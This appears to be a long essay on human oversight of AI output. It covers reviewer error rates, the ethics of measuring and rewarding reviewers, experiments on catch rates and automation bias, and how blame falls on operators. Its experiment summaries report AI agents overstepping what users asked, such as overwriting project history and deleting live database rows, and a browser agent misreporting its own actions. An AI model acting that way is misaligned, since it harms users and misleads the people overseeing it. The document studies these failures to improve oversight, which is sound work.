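The tutors' experience suggests that review doesn't have to take away discretion. They could largely decide when to work and what to look for, and they rated their autonomy highly. They complained much more about the repetition and purpose of the work. One said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students. Another wanted more than two verdicts to choose from for each conversation. Most liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to review, although they still found the task repetitive.

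### Signing someone else's judgement

In *The Decision No One Authored*, Walton (2026) imagines a recruiter who reviews an AI's ranking of job applicants. The company trained the system on its old hiring records to predict who would be a "high performer". The recruiter may overrule any ranking, and the company knows who approved each decision. But she has never examined the records or asked whether "high performer" is a good definition of merit. Walton says the recruiter controls the decision without being its author.

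Walton holds that authorship requires judgement at five points: choosing the system's purpose, setting standards for its output, verifying that output, deciding whether to act on it, and settling the final form that someone answers for. The insurer's reviewers can verify drafts and accept or reject them, but other people have decided what the AI is for and what counts as a valid claim.

Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, sets a less demanding standard, under which people own a judgement if they understand it, endorse it, can defend it and will take responsibility for correcting it. Ye's main example is peer review of research papers. A reviewer may adopt a criticism an AI wrote, after assessing it independently, but shouldn't submit one they can't evaluate. The organisers of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, used hidden prompts to detect banned uses of AI in reviews. Ye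 objects that detecting AI doesn't show whether the reviewer could have defended the review.

If being an author required setting the terms of every decision oneself, few employees would be authors. Clerks apply policies that head office wrote, and judges apply statutes. Walton allows for this, because an institution can also be an author. The insurer's directors could openly decide what counts as a valid claim and answer for that decision, and reviewers who applied it wouldn't be wronged. Reviewers have a stronger complaint if the company expects them to answer for a standard they have never seen or that nobody consciously chose. They also have a stronger complaint if they must sign refusals they haven't had time to understand, which fails even Ye's test.

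### Why admitting limits can protect people

The main reply to this objection is that describing people's limits is different from treating them as mere means. Reviewers get tired and run out of time whether or not anyone describes these limits, and describing them doesn't imply that nothing else about reviewers matters.

Ignoring reviewers' limits can also harm people. A manager who believes that conscientious reviewers catch everything has no reason to hire more of them, and has reason to suspect carelessness when an error gets through. A manager who expects some misses has a reason to check the working conditions first. Authorities that limit how many cervical slides one person may read in a day act on the same idea.

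Respect also requires telling reviewers what the company knows. Reviewers who know that their catch rate is 70%, and that it would be lower at 86 seconds a draft, can argue for more colleagues or refuse to sign. This gives them the chance to dissent, which O'Neill's test calls for. Mitchell and colleagues also start from the limits of human attention and skill, and conclude that developers should treat the needs of the people who oversee AI agents as equal in importance to the agents' capabilities.

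Some people object to treating a reviewer as something to optimise at all. Queen's University's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Technical Detail. It's an Ethical Position* describes keeping people involved as a moral decision. But a moral decision can have practical requirements. If the insurer owes its customers a human check on every refusal, it also has to allow enough time for the check, and it can't work out how much is enough without studying how people perform.

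The reply has a weakness. Managers could limit hours because workers say they are exhausted, without calculating anyone's error rate. To protect people, managers must admit that they have limits, but they don't always need to measure those limits. Measurement is most useful when a manager has to justify the cost of more reviewers to someone who doubts they are needed.

A company might also protect its reviewers only because tired reviewers miss errors, much as it would oil a machine. That protection would end whenever it cost more than it saved, and it wouldn't cover harms that don't affect accuracy. The eight tutors found their workload manageable, but many doubted that the work was worth doing, and measuring their catch rate wouldn't have revealed those doubts.

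### Surveillance through measurement

Critics reply that employers can also use figures about workers to watch, rush and dismiss people, whatever the original reason for collecting them. Miessler's *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk* quotes Doctorow's description of Amazon delivery drivers surrounded by AI cameras, which follow a driver's eyes and take off points for looking in the wrong direction. Someone could defend such cameras as a safety measure based on the limits of human attention, and the insurer would defend its table of miss rates in the same way.

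Munir and colleagues report similar developments in data annotation, including facial monitoring and brainwave tracking, which shift attention from the work to the worker's state of mind. They also report that the threat of non-payment leads annotators in poorer countries to suppress their own views and guess which answer the client wants. Claims reviewers whose jobs depended on matching an answer key would have the same incentive, and their scores might rise while the company learned less about its errors.

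Surveillance can also lead people to hide how they work. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists often used AI but didn't want to discuss it with colleagues in case they seemed lazy or careless. Ye warns that detailed records of how people work with AI can clarify what each contributed, but can also enable surveillance and crude judgements of effort. Reviewers who feared dismissal would similarly have good reason not to admit that they had stopped reading drafts properly by mid-afternoon.

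The rejoinder shows that good intentions are not enough, but not that reviewers would be safer if nobody measured errors. Employers can set quotas without knowing any error rates, because finished items are easy to count. If the insurer counts only finished drafts, the reviewer who reads least will look the most productive. An error rate is one of the few figures that can show a quota is too high. The danger depends on who can see the figures, whether they identify individuals and what managers may do with them.

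### One table, used to shorten shifts and then to set quotas

Suppose, using invented figures, that the insurer's reviewers miss 20% of wrong drafts in their first two hours, 30% in the next two and 40% in the last two. The average is 30%, so they miss about 2.9 of the 9.6 wrong drafts among each day's 480 careful checks. The company then hires two more reviewers and limits everyone to four hours of review a day, with other work for the remaining hours. Six people working four hours provide the same 24 hours of review. The average miss rate falls to 25%, or 2.4 drafts a day, and nobody has to review while exhausted.

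A year later, a new manager restores the six-hour shifts and finds the old table, which shows that reviewers can keep their miss rate down to 20%. The manager makes 20% the limit for every hour and warns anyone whose monthly miss rate for the last two hours of the shift is above 30%. Reviewers achieved the 20% under conditions that no longer exist, but the manager treats it as a measure of how hard people try.

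The new rule would be unfair even to someone who never tired. At 20 drafts an hour, a reviewer sees about 16 wrong drafts in the last two hours of each day over 20 working days. A reviewer whose true miss rate is 20% has about a one in five chance of missing five or more of the 16, which would exceed the 30% limit and bring a warning. The table was reliable enough for planning shifts because it combined many people's results, but one person's results for a month are too few to judge that person by.

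The reviewers could share the purpose of the shorter shifts. They couldn't have consented to the quota when they took part in the original tests, because nobody had told them their results might be used against them. The objection therefore applies to the quota but not to the shorter shifts, although both managers relied on the same numbers and described reviewers in the same way.

### A reviewer who may reject but never explain

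Suppose reviewers have plenty of time and catch 95% of wrong drafts, but can only press "approve" or "reject". The rejected drafts go to another team, and the reviewers never hear about them. This arrangement is excellent by the component model's usual measures. The system itself even enforces the reviewers' power to say no, which Medsker and Virmani say genuine oversight requires.

The reviewers still have no standing, because nobody can learn why they objected. This also harms the company, since the AI may repeat a mistake that any of them could have explained in a sentence. Munir and colleagues describe annotation projects where people discuss their disagreements and record their reasons. In conflict zones, for example, annotators can disagree about up to 71% of possible hate speech. Discussion among local experts can reveal context that a single label leaves out.

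However, explaining a judgement takes work. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) describes annotators who reflected on how their own backgrounds affected their judgements. Many identified things they couldn't know, such as what it is like to live with a disability. But some struggled to put intuitions into words, felt uncomfortable or returned to painful memories. If the insurer required a written reason for every rejection, some reviewers would probably approve doubtful drafts to avoid the work. It would be better to let them explain when they have something to say, count the time as part of the job, and make sure someone replies. The objection is right that this reviewer is treated badly, but the cause is the lack of a channel for explanations, which a catch rate can't reveal.

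### A plea for mercy

Suppose an AI system recommends sentences and a judge reviews them. Under the guidelines, a defendant should go to prison for two years. She asks for mercy because she is the only person who can care for her dying father. The AI recommends two years, but the judge lets her stay at home under supervision.

The judge's error rate depends on the standard used to decide whether the recommendation was wrong. If the standard is the guidelines, the judge has raised a false alarm, and so has every judge who shows mercy, because mercy means punishing someone less than the rules prescribe. If the standard is what most judges would have done, the error rate measures conformity. The court could still count factual errors, such as a conviction that belongs to another person with the same name, and check whether judges show mercy more often to some groups of defendants than to others.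 But neither figure would show whether this defendant should have received mercy.

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka argues that something is lost when AI makes sentencing decisions, even if it reaches the same conclusions as human experts. Defendants are entitled to recognition respect, Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people are owed simply as human moral agents. In Susienka's view, this respect requires a judge who understands what the sentence means for the defendant's life and takes responsibility for it. Judges who hand the decision to AI also diminish their own dignity, because they stop exercising their moral capacities. Facing individual defendants keeps judges asking whether the law's punishments are right.

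Susienka doubts that a power to overrule the AI would be enough, since psychological and institutional pressures discourage people from using it. But a human decision isn't enough either if the judge has only three minutes to make it. Measuring how long judges spend on each case could help protect the kind of attention Susienka values, though it would be a mistake to count their mercy as error.

### Which uses of the model wrong reviewers

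The objection fails when an organisation uses error rates to decide how many reviewers to employ, how long they should work or what information they need. The organisation is then treating the rates as facts about a job, and reviewers who understood this practice would often support it.

The objection does succeed when an organisation uses a score alone to decide whether someone keeps their job, collects figures for one purpose and uses them for another without telling the people concerned, or counts reasonable disagreement or mercy as error. In these cases, what reviewers know, want or could say in their own defence no longer affects how the organisation treats them, which is the charge in the third premise.

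The complaints about standing, skill and authorship also apply to organisations that have never calculated an error rate. An insurer that assumed its reviewers were careful could still ignore their objections and have them sign decisions they had no time to read.

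## How many AI errors reviewers catch and why they miss the rest

In tests, real reviewers of AI output have often caught less than the insurer's hypothetical 70% of errors. In the largest experiment, people stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous actions. Review of notes dictated by doctors has worked much better, so low rates aren't inevitable.

### One dangerous command in each session

In 2026 Anthropic tested whether auto mode, the automated check that now handles most approvals in Claude Code, was at least as safe as a typical user. It hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Approving the command did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

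The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers rejected 6 that the check allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

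| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a person review whatever the check allowed raised the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The check allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of them. If people's misses were independent of the software's, the testers would have caught 13.6%, or about 16, and chance alone would produce so large a shortfall less than one time in a hundred. Some commands probably looked harmless to both people and software.

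Reviewers might catch more errors on their own projects. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* examines what an earlier version of the automated check missed. In most cases, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's history. Users know what they meant by such a request, but a tester on an unfamiliar project has to guess.

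The testers also had none of their own files at risk, which may have made them careless. But they knew they were being watched, which gave them a reason to be careful that most developers at work don't have. It is hard to say whether real users would do better or worse.

A fair comparison also needs the false alarm rate, since software that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic doesn't give that rate for either side in this experiment. The earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for the company's employees, so the software probably didn't reach its 89% catch rate by blocking nearly everything. That version also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

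The missing figure matters even more for the testers, because it would help explain why they did so badly. If they rejected 3% of safe commands, their sensitivity (d′) was only about 0.8, lower than that of the undergraduates who had one second to judge a blood cell. If they rejected one safe command in a thousand, their d′ was about 2, which would mean they could tell dangerous commands from safe ones fairly well but were very reluctant to reject any.

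Anthropic was testing its own product, so it had an interest in the result. Even so, it advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Approval fatigue in everyday use

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention from approving many requests, nearly all of them harmless. The experiment is better evidence of it than the 3% rejection rate for Claude Code's everyday permission prompts, because the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

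Users reject 39% of plans, but fatigue may not explain why this rate differs from the rate for prompts. A plan describes a whole piece of work, and a user may reject it because they would prefer to do the job another way. Users also see far fewer plans than prompts, and each plan gives them more to think about.

Users' settings show more directly that many don't want to be asked. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Some of these rules allow any command, and many others allow programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. People who avoid prompts no longer review individual actions, so a catch rate measured at the prompts doesn't apply to them.

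Anthropic also studied sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of those in which people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But an AI model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing different work.

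*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often, but also interrupted agents more often. Some of these users may have switched from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong, which may be more useful. The measurements don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

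### Programmers and doctors checking AI work

A permission prompt interrupts someone who is doing something else. People might do better with a finished piece of work and time to examine it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people who each completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automated check in two, and passed the check but broke one of the task's requirements in two. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

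Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 misses, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but much of it couldn't have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's bill. Running the supplied example again didn't expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the balance should then have been zero.

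In 34 of the 43 misses, the participant never produced evidence of the defect. In five, the participant misread evidence that was on the screen, and in four, the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it. An employer who saw only that its reviewers were busy running tests would have had little idea how many errors they were missing.

The 39% is an average over very different defects and people. Participants caught 8% of the hidden defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest. Beginners caught 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced.

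Doctors did no better with AI-drafted messages to patients. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafts, four of them wrong. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, which implies a catch rate of 25 to 35%. The doctors sent 35 to 45% of the wrong drafts unedited. Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

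*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 12 employees of a large technology company who supervised an agent that used a web browser. The employees could edit the agent's plan or take over at any point. The final result was still wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes and ten of twelve attempts to compare ticket prices. In the failed pizza order, the agent logged that it had put three items in the basket when there were only two, and the participant read the log and believed it. These figures measure how often the person and the agent failed together, so they don't give a catch rate.

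*For the record*, a review of research on AI note-taking, reports that human review of medical notes produced by speech recognition reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were so common that nobody could have assumed a note was correct. Clinicians who review notes of their own consultations can also check them against their memory of what happened. Even so, *For the record* warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

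Good review also took time. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note.

### People miss rare errors more often

Speech recognition made mistakes in most notes, but only 2% of the insurer's drafts are wrong. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed that rare targets are easier to miss. They asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping objects in pictures that loosely resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

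People who seldom find a target give up each search sooner and want more evidence before reporting one. In signal detection theory, this demand for more evidence is a higher threshold, and Wolfe's group later found in experiments that it accounts for most of the effect. People's ability to tell a target from a harmless object changes much less.

A higher threshold can even be sensible. Suppose one of the insurer's reviewers, with a d′ of 2.17, wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting misses and false alarms equally. If half of the drafts were wrong, the best threshold would catch 86% of the errors and flag 14% of the sound drafts. If only 2% were wrong, the best threshold for the same reviewer, with the same skill, would catch 24% of the errors and flag 0.2% of the sound drafts. But the insurer probably thinks a wrongful refusal is much worse than an unnecessary second look, and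 would want far more flags.

Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff suggested in 2007 that many misses in such experiments were slips of the hand. People who press "no" hundreds of times may press it again just as they notice the target. When Fleck and Mitroff let volunteers correct their last answer, the volunteers missed far fewer rare targets. A reviewer who clicks through approval prompts could easily make the same slip, and often can't undo it.

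Hasty clicks can't fully explain the effect, which also occurs in slower professional work. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped test mammograms into the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the test mammograms. When radiologists read the same images in a set where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

Reviewers can miss most errors even when errors are common. A third of the tasks that Dissanayake and colleagues set had a hidden defect, and participants missed most of these defects.

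### Attention falls during a long watch

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they began to miss them. To test this, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps, once a second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps, which happened 12 times in each half-hour, among 1,800 movements.

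Volunteers missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and between 26% and 28% in each of the next three half-hours. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement. Most of it happened early, so volunteers did not do much worse at the end of the two-hour watch than after 45 minutes.

The testers' fall from 17% to 5% looks like a steeper version of the same decline, but tiredness may not be the only cause. Each harmless prompt also gave the testers more reason to expect the next to be harmless. Every tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest to click.

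Reviewers don't always miss more errors the longer they work. In the programming experiment, the catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Between rounds, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results, and several said they then checked more carefully. They had this feedback and varied problems to solve, whereas Mackworth's volunteers watched a pointer.

### People lean on a machine that is usually right

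Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied control rooms, explained in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* why automating a job can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to check that the automation works. They also leave that person the tasks they couldn't automate, which are often the most difficult. The person gets less practice but has to step in when something unusual goes wrong.

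Bainbridge also noticed that if a company uses a computer because it can weigh more information than a person, the person can't fully check the computer's decisions by repeating the work. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable. An insurance reviewer with 86 seconds for each draft can do no more than that either.

Ten years later, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how well people notice the failures of an automated monitor they rely on. Volunteers in a simple flight simulator had to steer and manage fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. They noticed only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. People who only had to monitor the engines caught nearly all the failures, so competing work partly explained the misses.

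In a 2010 review of this research, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that both experts and beginners pay too little attention to automation when they have other work to do, and that neither practice nor instructions reliably prevent this. They found that the same inattention underlies automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other available information contradicts it.

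Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated automation bias in 1999 with students in a simulated cockpit. Students without a computer aid responded to 97% of the events they were supposed to notice, while students with an aid responded to only 59% of the events it did not report. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, although they knew the instruments were accurate.

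Doctors reading medical images can make the same mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each came with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The wrong ratings had a large effect:

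| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the best group was right less than half the time when the AI was wrong. The researchers had made up the AI's ratings, so a real product's mistakes might be easier or harder to spot. The errors were fairly common, so rarity is probably not the main reason the radiologists missed them.

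A visible failure can make people suspicious again, but perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent's previous piece of code had visibly failed. When the agent had completed one task correctly between the failure and the hidden defect, they caught 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the result is only suggestive.

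If reliable machines make people careless, a less reliable one might lead to better decisions. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this idea with 181 professional recruiters. Each judged whether 44 job applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so each judgment had a correct answer. Recruiters worked without AI or with one of three AI systems, and those with AI knew roughly how accurate it was. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to 20 dollars for accuracy.

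The main analysis covers the last 32 applications and leaves out recruiters who failed an attention check:

| AI system | AI's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| Weaker | 75% | 75% | 30 |
| Stronger | 85% | 74% | 19 |
| Nearly perfect | over 99% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the stronger AI, a statistically significant difference. The difference in accuracy, 75% against 74%, could easily be chance. On Dell'Acqua's second measure of accuracy, which accounted for how confident recruiters were in each decision, the group with the weaker AI did better, but the result was only borderline significant.

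Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that repeating the experiment would reproduce the gap in accuracy. The instructions also described the stronger system as performing "very well" and the weaker one as performing "well", and recruiters may have reacted to those words more than to the percentages.

Collins also points out that recruiters with the stronger AI scored 74%, but would have scored 85% if they had accepted all its recommendations. They must therefore have overturned about 11 more correct recommendations than wrong ones in every 100 applications. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was right more than 99% of the time scored only 85%, because they overruled it in about 15% of cases. The recruiters may have spent too little time on each application, but they also had too much faith in their own judgement.

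Collins concludes that organisations should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. That makes sense if the person has no information that the AI lacks. But a doctor who remembers the consultation is much better able to overrule the AI's draft.

### Careful checking stops paying as AI improves

Some reviewers check less because they have decided checking isn't worth the effort. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed people about everyday AI use, and one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others checked less when they were in a hurry or the task seemed unimportant.

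Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that the rarer an AI's errors become, the more an organisation has to pay people to keep looking for them. The school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, summarises this "human-AI contracting paradox". *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) gives a general mathematical version.

In their model, the AI is wrong with probability p. A reviewer who makes an effort e finds and corrects an AI error with probability q(e), and the effort costs the reviewer c(e), in time or tiredness. The employer can't see the effort, only whether the final answer is correct. If the employer pays a bonus R for each correct answer, the reviewer's expected gain is:

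R × (1 − p + p × q(e)) − c(e)

The AI is right with probability 1 − p, and in those cases the reviewer gets the bonus even without reading anything. Effort affects only the term p × q(e), which shrinks as the AI improves.

The insurer makes a simple example. Suppose its reviewers either check a draft properly, which catches 70% of errors, or approve it unread. A check takes three minutes, and at 30 dollars an hour that time is worth 1.50 dollars to the reviewer. Checking raises the expected bonus by R × p × 0.7, so it pays only if:

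R ≥ 1.50 / (0.7 × p)

When 2% of drafts are wrong, the bonus has to be at least 107 dollars for each correct decision. If the AI improves, it has to be larger:

| Share of drafts that are wrong | Smallest bonus that works | Average pay per draft, unread | Average pay per draft, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $107.14 | $105.00 | $106.50 |
| 0.5% | $428.57 | $426.43 | $427.93 |
| 0.1% | $2,142.86 | $2,140.71 | $2,142.21 |

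In every row, the careful reviewer earns only $1.50 more than the one who reads nothing. Reviewers earn almost all of their money because the AI was accurate.

Suppose each wrong decision does 430 dollars of harm and 2% of drafts are wrong. A check then prevents an average of 6.02 dollars of harm and takes 1.50 dollars' worth of time, so the company should want it done. But motivating the reviewer in this way would cost 106.50 dollars a draft, which no insurer would pay. At an error rate of 0.5%, a check prevents about 1.50 dollars of harm, which barely covers the time. Below that rate, a reviewer who stops checking is doing what the company should prefer, unless some errors are much more harmful than others.

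Yin and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond simple bonuses. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers and reviewers care only about expected income, the cost of maintaining any given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the error rate. More complicated schemes, such as a large reward for a perfect month, might be cheaper. But if pay depends only on accuracy, its cost must still grow without limit as p approaches zero, at least in line with the logarithm of 1/p. That is much slower growth, since a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.01% multiplies 1/p by 100 but only doubles its logarithm.

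These results assume that pay can't be negative. An employer who could fine reviewers could motivate them much more cheaply. With 2% of drafts wrong, a fine of 107 dollars for each wrong decision that goes out would give the same incentive as the bonus. Pay of 2.14 dollars a draft would then cover the reviewer's time and the average fine. But a reviewer who checked 120 drafts a day with full care would still miss 30% of the errors and lose about 77 dollars a day in fines. At an error rate of 0.1%, the fine for a single miss would be 2,143 dollars, more than a week's pay.

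In the model, employers also can't see how much effort reviewers make, and reviewers work only for money. In practice, an employer can see how long a reviewer spends on a draft, which is an informative but imperfect measure of effort. Participants in the programming experiment spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Many reviewers also care about the customer or patient. Knowledge at Wharton claims that professional norms aren't enough to sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but gives no measurements.

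Incentives seem to influence how people check. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an experiment in which bonuses aimed at the cases where human judgement was most useful improved the joint results of people and AI. The bonuses also increased mental effort, and people completed fewer tasks. Yin and colleagues propose a different bonus, paid for catching seeded errors, which are mistakes the employer deliberately places among the items. The reward for effort then no longer depends on how often the AI fails.

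Reviewers who face the same incentives may still behave differently if their checking skill differs. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to the AI without checking. The worker weighs the benefit of catching errors against the effort of looking for them. Among workers who do best by using the AI, it is rational for those below a certain level of checking skill not to check at all. Training a weak checker could therefore have no effect until they pass that level. This result doesn't depend on laziness or bias, but it does assume that workers weigh benefit and effort correctly.

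Knowledge at Wharton lists three choices a rational manager might make when oversight becomes too expensive: limit the use of AI, accept its occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. The third would be a mistake for the insurer. With the older AI, 6 wrong decisions a day got past reviewers who checked every draft. The better AI makes only 5 mistakes a day, so fewer wrong decisions would reach customers even if nobody checked its drafts. A less reliable system would make sense only if the better one's remaining errors were much more harmful and alert reviewers could catch them.

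## Who is to blame when an overloaded reviewer misses an error

Suppose the insurer's AI drafts a refusal of a valid claim, and one of the four reviewers signs it. She signs 250 decisions that day, which leaves her 1.44 minutes for each, too little for a careful check. When the customer complains, a manager finds her signature and says she is responsible for the mistake.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

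The manager may mean that the reviewer helped cause the mistake. She did, because the refusal would not have gone out if she had rejected it. The engineers who built the system and the executive who decided that four reviewers were enough also helped cause it. But people can cause harm without being at fault, as when a careful driver hits a child who runs out from behind a parked car.

The manager may instead mean that checking claims is her job. A job description lists duties, but it doesn't show whether the person had the time and information to carry them out.

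Being responsible can also mean having to answer for an outcome, by explaining it to the people it harmed and putting it right. People sometimes have to do this for things they didn't do. Parents pay for a window their child broke, and ministers answer to parliament for the mistakes of officials they have never met.

Finally, the manager may mean that she deserves blame, which could justify anger or punishment. This is the most serious charge, and it doesn't follow from any of the others. *AI Workslop* (de Fine Licht, 2026), an article about workers who pass poor AI output to colleagues, argues that people who have done something wrong may not deserve blame for it. They may have lacked control because of impossible deadlines or conflicting orders. Or they may have lacked knowledge because their instructions misled them or they had no way to tell that the work was bad.

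De Fine Licht also separates judging what someone did from deciding what they should do next. For example, the insurer could ask the reviewer to take a training course to prevent future mistakes, without implying that she deserves blame for this one.

### Operators who absorb the blame

After an accident, people are often too quick to blame whoever was at the controls. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming an operator who had little control protects the technology's reputation, and this can happen without anyone planning it.

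Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes couldn't replace it because workers had left the valves on those pipes closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that they were closed. The operators had no direct reading of the water level either. They inferred it from a tank that stayed full, concluded that there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted.

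The operators' actions made the accident worse, and Elish doesn't deny it. But managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident, and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Engineers had designed a control room that hid information the operators needed. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found systemic problems, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

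The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had more information. In 2009, as they flew from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors. The autopilot could no longer work, so the pilots had to take over. One of them pulled the nose up, which stalled the plane. The standard remedy for a stall is to push the nose down. The plane hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

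The aircraft's design added to the confusion. At one point the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses, where pilots monitor more than they fly. Airbus had also begun replacing this type of sensor because of icing, but the sensors on this plane hadn't yet been replaced.

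French investigators cited the system's feedback and the crew's training and reactions, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish points to how authorities certify autopilots, which count as working correctly if they give the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that standard the autopilot had not failed, so only the pilots could have failed.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered none. Newspapers blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. The technicians could not see the fault, and by the time the public heard about the accidents, almost two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form soon after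 a well-publicised accident, before anyone has looked much beyond the operator for a cause.

Elish chose these cases as illustrations, so they show how the pattern arises but not how common it is. She studied public perceptions, mainly in the United States, more than court judgments.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Elish also discusses a more recent crash, but wrote before the investigation and the criminal case ended. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

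The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her personal phone. Records showed that her account had streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. She looked up about one second before the impact. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

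The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it predicted an imminent collision. It then delayed braking for a second, as Uber had designed it to do, in case the alarm was false and to let the driver take over.

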